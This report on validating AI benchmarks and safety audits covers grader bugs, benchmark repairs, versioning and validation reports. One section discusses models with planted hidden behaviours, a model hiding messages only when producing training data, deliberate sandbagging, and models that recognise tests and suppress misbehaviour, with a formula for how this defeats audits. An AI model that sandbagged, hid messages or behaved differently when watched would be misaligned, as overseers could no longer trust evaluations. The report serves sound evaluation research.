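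Programmed graders can also give a wrong safety result. According to Stanford AIMS's *BBQ* page, the BBQ benchmark asks multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. It asks each question once with too little information to answer it and once with enough. When there is too little information, the right choice is the option that means "unknown", and choosing a person may reveal a stereotype.

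The grader therefore has to identify which option means "unknown". In LM Eval, the harness with the TriviaQA discrepancy, the code for BBQ relied on the "unknown" answers always being in the same positions in a list. Zhao and colleagues report that when a user ran it on a version of the data with a different layout, it misclassified over 8,000 answers without any error message.

The position and wording of the "unknown" option can vary. In a version of the data published by the research institute Ai2, a question about who is trustworthy with children has "Not known" as its last option. Another question asks which of two equally qualified applicants a college rejected. Its first option is "Can't be determined" and its last is the name of a Black applicant. A grader that always treated the last option as "unknown" would accept the stereotyped answer to that question as unbiased and mark the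 correct one wrong.

Such an error can make a model look more or less biased, depending on which answers it affects. Zhao and colleagues don't report the error's direction or the total number of answers, so readers can't tell from their account how far off the bias scores were.

Two scripts would make good controls. One finds the "unknown" option by its wording and always chooses it, so it should get every question right when information is missing and every question wrong when there is enough. The other always names the person who fits the stereotype, so it should get the most biased score possible. If either script gets a different result, the harness is misreading answers.

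### Whether planted behaviours are a fair test

Auditors may find a planted behaviour more easily than one that a model developed on its own, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge about their own models. Training a model on a narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internal activity, while a behaviour that emerges from ordinary training may be spread more widely. If so, detection rates measured on planted behaviours are too high, which makes the limits calculated from those rates too low.

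The bias could also run the other way. The red team in the sandbagging study trained its models directly to underperform, so the models never had to plan to do so in their written reasoning, where auditors might have noticed. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a model that works out its own strategy could be easier to catch because its reasoning might reveal the plan, or harder if it adapts to the auditors' attempts to detect it.

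Models with planted behaviours are useful even if those behaviours are easier to find than natural ones, because an audit that misses them will probably miss natural ones too. The 22% success rate on the hardest AuditBench models would then be an upper limit on the same agent's success rate on natural cases. A high success rate is harder to interpret. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which of them future models will resemble. A cautious evaluator would use the lowest success rate among them, but even that could be too high, because a natural behaviour could be harder to find than any of the planted ones.

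Using known natural cases avoids the problem of planting. Anthropic's first review of its misconfigured cybersecurity tests found six of the seven runs that the company now counts, or 86%. However, known cases include only those that someone eventually found, so a detection rate based on them is probably too high.

A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier studies in which leading models behaved differently during evaluations. If a model recognises a share w of the trials and suppresses the behaviour in those, the evaluation's sensitivity falls from s to

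s(1 − w)

If sensitivity is 60% and the model recognises 80% of the trials as tests, the effective sensitivity is only 12%. Zero hits in 500 trials then rules out only rates above 5%. If the model recognises every trial, running more trials can't limit how often the behaviour might occur in real use. w can't be estimated from planted models, because a different model may be better or worse at recognising the same test.

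Researchers can plant behaviours that appear only in certain situations. One AuditBench model hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when it believes it is producing training data. Finding such a behaviour shows that auditors can discover some hidden conditions, but not that they would catch a model that misbehaves only when it isn't being audited.

Training partly solves this problem for hidden abilities, because it doesn't rely on the model choosing to cooperate. It worked on both sandbagging models in the UK study, though Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities may be easier to restore in models with a password than in a model that underperforms for reasons of its own. Training can't reveal harmful intentions in the same way. If evaluators train a model to deceive people and it does, they know that it can, but not whether it would have done so without the training.

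## Auditing the audit, and keeping an instrument valid

Every check on an evaluation relies on something else that could be wrong. Human labels are used to test an LLM judge, and experts check the labels, but experts make mistakes too. An auditor's own code or setup can also be faulty. When Kim first ran DeepSWE's reference solutions, all 113 failed because the auditor's machine lacked a plugin. An auditor is likely to question a result that extreme, but many faults in an audit produce believable numbers.

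### Five kinds of fault in one audit

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, describe faults in their own audit code. They were checking whether five safety benchmarks respond to the right things, using 200 questions from each and two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Their method was to edit the questions. New formatting or wording should leave a model's score unchanged, while an edit that reverses the point of a question should usually change it. They summarised the results as a ratio:

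R = A / max(F, S, 0.01)

Here A, F and S are the average changes in score after edits to the meaning, the format and the wording, respectively. The 0.01 keeps the ratio finite when F and S are close to zero. The table shows the five kinds of fault, one of which occurred in three forms.

| Kind of fault | What went wrong | What a reader would have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that do nothing | The scoring program ignored new answer labels on TruthfulQA and BBQ | A model unaffected by formatting |
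| Failed answer extraction | The program could read only 44% of Qwen's TruthfulQA answers and marked the rest wrong | A model sensitive to formatting |
| Scoring that breaks the benchmark's rules | On CrowS-Pairs, the program counted the stereotyped sentence as correct | 99% accuracy, which looks like fairness |
| | On TruthfulQA, the correct options always came first | A perfect score |
| | On ToxiGen, the program could not see the answers it was comparing | A strong response to meaning and none to formatting |
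| Uncertainty that ignores pairing | The program resampled original and edited questions separately | A misleading margin of error |
| One metric for opposite aims | A fair model should not change its BBQ answer when the social group changes | A ratio of zero, from either a fair model or a broken benchmark |

The ToxiGen fault appeared while the researchers were repairing an earlier one. In ToxiGen, the model judges whether a statement is toxic. The new program compared the probabilities of two possible answers, but it requested only the model's 50 most likely next tokens. On most questions neither answer was among them, so the program fell back on the more common label. Formatting and wording edits then had no effect, while edits to the meaning changed the correct label and produced an A of 0.2. The formula gives a ratio of 0.2/0.01, or 20, which looks excellent even though most of the answers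 had not come from the model. The researchers noticed the fault only when they inspected the raw probabilities.

Faulty scoring code often gives plausible results. When the program can't find an answer, it marks the question wrong or picks a default, so the score stays between 0 and 1 and the fault is harder to notice than a crash would be.

The pairing fault affects the margin of error. If x and y are a model's scores on the original and edited questions, the variance of the change is

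Var(y − x) = Var(x) + Var(y) − 2 Cov(x, y)

Resampling the two sets separately drops the last term. Suppose a model scores 50% on both the original and edited versions of 200 questions, with a correlation of 0.8 between its results on the two. The standard error of the change is 2.2 points, but resampling separately gives 5.0.

Li and colleagues attribute six of the seven faults to their original code and one to the repairs. The label fault was also at least partly a failed repair, because they had corrected the program that displayed the prompt but not the separate file that scored it. When they checked the display program, almost every edit took effect, but none did in the scoring file. After all the repairs, the verdict changed for seven of the ten model-benchmark combinations.

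The study proposes six checks that a result should pass before anyone relies on it. Mistral's ratio of 85 on XSTest, the highest in the study, fails two of them. The model's score of 56.5% was not clearly above the 50% expected from guessing, and F and S were so small that dividing by them inflated the ratio. No combination could have passed all six checks, because two were still only proposals. The study shows that these faults happen, but with one team and two models it can't show how common they are.

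The researchers also want auditors to publish a log of every fault, including how they found it, how it appeared in the results and how much fixing it changed those results. They think an entry can't be audited without the figures from before and after the fix. Their own appendix refers readers to files they did not release with the paper for most of those figures.

### What can end the regress

A second checker helps little if it makes the same mistakes as the first, so auditors should combine methods with different weaknesses. Buchanan and colleagues tested their AI auditing workflow on 34 tasks from Harbor-Index, the unfinished benchmark whose shared grading code had two bugs. The workflow flagged 14 tasks, and the benchmark's team confirmed 12 of them. The team also reviewed the 20 unflagged tasks and found faults the workflow had missed, including a wrong reference answer, a grader that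 gave inconsistent verdicts, and a question with two plausible answers. If those three were all it missed, the workflow caught 12 of 15 faulty tasks, or 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 96%.

The same workflow looks worse on Terminal-Bench, where its published precision and recall imply it flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 the maintainers repaired. But the workflow had helped choose those repairs, so this comparison is not an independent test. The review of all 34 Harbor-Index tasks is better evidence, despite its small size.

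Evaluators can measure how well reviewers do by planting errors. Suppose an evaluator changes 20 correct labels in a set without telling the reviewers which ones. The reviewers catch 16 of them, along with 24 labels that were already wrong. At a detection rate of 80%, the set originally had about 24/0.8, or 30, wrong labels, so about six remain. The uncertainty in the detection rate alone means the number remaining could be anywhere from one to 19. The estimate is also too low if the planted errors are easier to find than natural ones. Li and colleagues point out that auditors can plant only the faults they already know about, and for that reason recorded the faults that actually occurred in their own audit.

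Evidence that anyone can check resolves some disputes. If two reviewers disagree about a software patch, an input that crashes the patched program resolves the dispute, whoever found it. Essays and advice rarely offer such evidence, so evaluators can report how often people disagree about them and avoid claims that depend on the disputed cases.

Evaluators can stop checking once the errors that may remain are too few to change the decision. If at most a share u of each model's verdicts is wrong, each score is off by at most u, and one model's lead over another by at most 2u. If u is 2%, the lead could be off by as much as four points, which is enough to reverse a three-point lead but not a ten-point one.

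### Why validation expires

A validated instrument can become inaccurate without anyone editing it, because the models it measures improve. Let t be the share of tasks that a model truly solves, and f the share of its correct work that the grader rejects. If the grader makes no false passes, the share of the model's failures that are really grading errors is

tf / [1 − t(1 − f)]

The table uses an f of 5%.

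| Tasks truly solved | Reported score | Failures that are grading errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 17% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 49% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 83% |

The same grader errors that barely matter for a weak model account for most of a very strong model's failures. On CORE-Bench, for example, at least seven of the ten failures in Opus 4.5's better run were false fails. The rate at which the grader fails correct solutions, f, may also rise with stronger models, because they find correct solutions that the test's author never considered.

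Software packages and websites also change, and companies replace the models that evaluators use as judges. Even the model under test may differ from the one its name suggests. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the EU), warns that a hosting company may serve a degraded version, for example one that stores the model's numbers less precisely. It recommends running a small set of tasks, comparing the results with published scores, and investigating any large gap.

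Evaluators don't have to repeat every check after every change.

| What changed | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| Software packages, websites or machines | Reference solutions, null agents, and tests of isolation and resource limits |
| The judge model, its prompt or its scale | The judge's error rates on labelled outputs kept aside for testing |
| The model under test | Human review of a random sample of its passes and fails, and new judge labels if its style or ability differs |
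| One task or its tests | That task's reference solution, known wrong solutions and stored outputs |
| Shared grading code | All the known-answer controls and all the stored outputs |
| The scaffold or prompt format | Answer extraction, resource limits and access to the answers |
| The method or target of a safety audit | Models with and without the planted behaviour |

### What changed in Terminal-Bench

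Before releasing Terminal-Bench 2.0, its developers tried to exploit the tests and had people and language models review the tasks. Within months, the benchmark had more than 50 open user reports of faulty tasks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan and colleagues argue that developers should therefore maintain a benchmark continuously, as they would any other software.

They counted the causes behind the 28 repaired tasks, allowing more than one per task. In 16 tasks the instructions didn't match the tests, in 12 something outside the task had changed (the maintainers count nine), and in eight the environment or its limits were at fault. A few repairs produced most of the effect, as these average pass rates show.

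| Task | What the maintainers changed | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | Tests | 5% | 80% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | Instructions, environment, tests and limits | 5% | 69% |
| polyglot-rust-c | Tests | 5% | 67% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | Instructions and memory | 15% | 67% |
| sam-cell-seg | Instructions and tests | 0% | 53% |
| overfull-hbox | Reference solution | 53% | 37% |

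The first five account for 63% of the movement in the repaired tasks. Together, the 28 changes add about 4.2 points to the average agent's score across all 89 tasks. Not every repair raised scores. In overfull-hbox, the grader had been accepting wrong outputs because a faulty build had left it without the correct data.

The gains went mostly to stronger agents. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained over seven points more than the general trend and rose three places, while the two weakest agents scored lower than before. Nineteen of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, and weak agents seldom solve hard tasks even when the grading is fair. This fits the expectation that false fails matter most for the strongest agents. The order of the 19 agents still changed little overall, so the old version measured broad differences reasonably well but was poor at ranking agents with similar scores.

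Two careful repairs of the same benchmark can also differ. The AI company Z.ai had already released its own corrected version, with environment changes that raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Where the instructions and tests disagreed, Z.ai rewrote the instructions to match the tests, while the 2.1 team more often relaxed the tests to accept any correct solution. Rewriting the instructions can give away part of the answer. Relaxing the tests keeps the task equally hard, but someone then has to confirm that the tests still reject wrong solutions.

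### Revising a benchmark without losing the record

Constant revision creates a serious problem, because scores from March and September may no longer measure the same thing. If a new model scores five points higher on a revised benchmark, readers can't tell whether the gain came from the model or the revision. Freezing the benchmark's files avoids this problem only at first, because the websites they depend on can still change. A frozen test that rejects correct answers will also hide real progress among the best models.

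Buchanan and colleagues propose numbered releases with a public record of changes and a digest for each task, a short code computed from the task's files that changes if they do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends three-part version numbers, with the first part marking a major redesign, the second an addition or adjustment, and the third a bug fix. This convention can mislead readers of scores, since the move from Terminal-Bench 2.0 to 2.1 looks minor but changed individual scores by up to 12 points. Each release should therefore state how much it changed the scores of a few agents tested on both versions.

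Storing outputs can reduce the number of new runs needed to keep old results comparable, because evaluators can regrade the outputs after a change that affects only the grading. The published list of changes suggests that this would be possible for 11 of the 28 Terminal-Bench tasks, where the maintainers altered only the tests or the reference solution; the other 17 need new runs. Regrading requires the files that each agent left behind, since a transcript alone may not be enough to rerun the tests.

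New runs also add random variation. In four tasks, the maintainers changed only a reference solution that agents never see, and the description of the repairs gives no other reason for scores to change. Average pass rates on those tasks still fell by between zero and seven points. A formula for converting old scores would also be imprecise. The trend across the 19 agents converts 60% on version 2.0 to about 64.5% on version 2.1, but Opus 4.6 in Claude Code would have scored more than seven points above that prediction. For an important comparison, evaluators should run both models on the same version.

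### What a validation report should contain

A validation report gives readers the evidence they need to decide whether a score supports a particular claim. The entries below are for an invented benchmark of 200 tasks.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Comparing coding agents that differ by at least ten points |
| Versions | Benchmark 2.1.0, with the exact versions of the harness, scaffold, model, judge and judge prompt |
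| Known-answer controls | 195 reference solutions passed all three runs; the null agent passed no tasks; the grader rejected 58 of 60 confirmed wrong solutions |
| Grader error | Sensitivity 94% (95% interval 87–98%) and specificity 88% (80–94%), each from 100 labelled outputs |
| Audit sampling | Reviewers checked all 40 disputed tasks and found six faults, then checked 50 of the other 160 at random and found one |
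| Unresolved tasks | Five, which the score counts as failures |
| Excluded trials | 12 of 600, all because the machine failed before the agent started |

A reader can estimate from the sampling entry that the benchmark has about nine faulty tasks (6 + 160 × 1/50). The unresolved tasks also give a range for the score. If an agent passed 138 of the other 195, its score lies between 69.0% and 71.5%. Excluded trials matter because there can be many of them. Buchanan and colleagues disclosed that they left about 27% of trials out of one analysis because infrastructure had failed.

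Measures of reliability need this evidence even more than ordinary scores do. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton researchers report that wrong answer keys in τ-bench made agents look overconfident, because agents got no credit for some answers that were confident and correct. On a subset without the known errors, almost every agent scored better on measures of how well it predicts its own success.

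### What official guidance and developers offer now

Official guidance covers much of this list, though mostly as advice. The Princeton researchers were commenting on a draft of NIST's voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks, published in January 2026. By their account, it covers debugging and statistical uncertainty, and suggests reporting results for individual tasks. It describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. NIST's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* explains that the institute has used AI tools to find cheating in its own tests. In November 2026, NIST opened another draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, on studies of how much AI improves what people can do.

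The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is more specific about graders. It recommends checking LLM judges against human verdicts on a representative sample, keeping the judge's logs as well as the model's, and recording the exact version of the code. It also recommends small trial runs, but not the reference solutions and null agents that would make those runs informative, and it leaves most guidance on agents to other documents. It advises evaluators to read transcripts, particularly of failed or unusual runs. Reading only those transcripts would miss most false passes, so evaluators should also read a random sample of ordinary successes.

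The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) carries more legal weight. Developers can follow it to comply with the EU's AI Act or show compliance in another way, with enforcement due from August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The international guide says the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity here means roughly that a result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test. The code also requires strong efforts to bring out a model's abilities and to limit deception during tests, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises. A developer could use known-answer controls and published error rates to help show that it meets these requirements.

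*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a simpler rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would report how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, any requirements hidden in the tests, the steps taken against leaks, and the remaining uncertainty. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would also show a score for that part alone.

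Developers' current practice falls well short of this. Anthropic and OpenAI have added footnotes about possible memorisation to some coding scores, and OpenAI published its reasons for withdrawing its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. But Ganhotra notes that OpenAI did not release its verdict on each task, so nobody else can check the verdicts or calculate a score on only the sound tasks. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal coding benchmark without describing the tasks or how it vetted them.

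Publishing the full audit trail would reveal test questions that need to stay secret, since developers could train on them. For a private benchmark, a reasonable compromise is to publish the control results, error rates and number of faults, and let an outside auditor inspect the tasks. The audit trail should also include the grader's error rates, which are missing from Ganhotra's summary of the proposal.

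### Who should pay

Known-answer controls and AI auditors such as BenchGuard cost very little, but skilled labour is expensive, as the long repair of OSWorld showed. The international guide acknowledges that outside evaluators may have to choose between checks, but does not say which should come first. The sensible order is to run the known-answer controls, then label a random sample of the model's outputs, and then pay experts to examine disputed tasks.

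Benchmark authors should pay for the controls before release, since they already have the reference solutions and one run protects every later user. Asking them to fund years of maintenance is harder to justify, because many are academics and the companies that advertise the scores get much of the benefit. A company that uses a score to sell a model or argue that the model is safe should pay to validate the instrument for that purpose. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, people who drafted the EU code's safety chapter said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would carry its heaviest duties. Those companies can afford expert review more easily than a university group.

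A company that pays for an audit may influence it. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the EU code requires independent outside evaluators, except when a model is demonstrably similar in safety to one that already complies or when the company can't find a qualified evaluator. Independence also depends on the contract, which should let the auditor choose the random sample, require it to set the checks before seeing any scores, and give it the right to publish the faults it finds. Public funding makes most sense for shared resources that no single company has a reason to provide, such as labelled outputs from many models and sets of models with planted behaviours.
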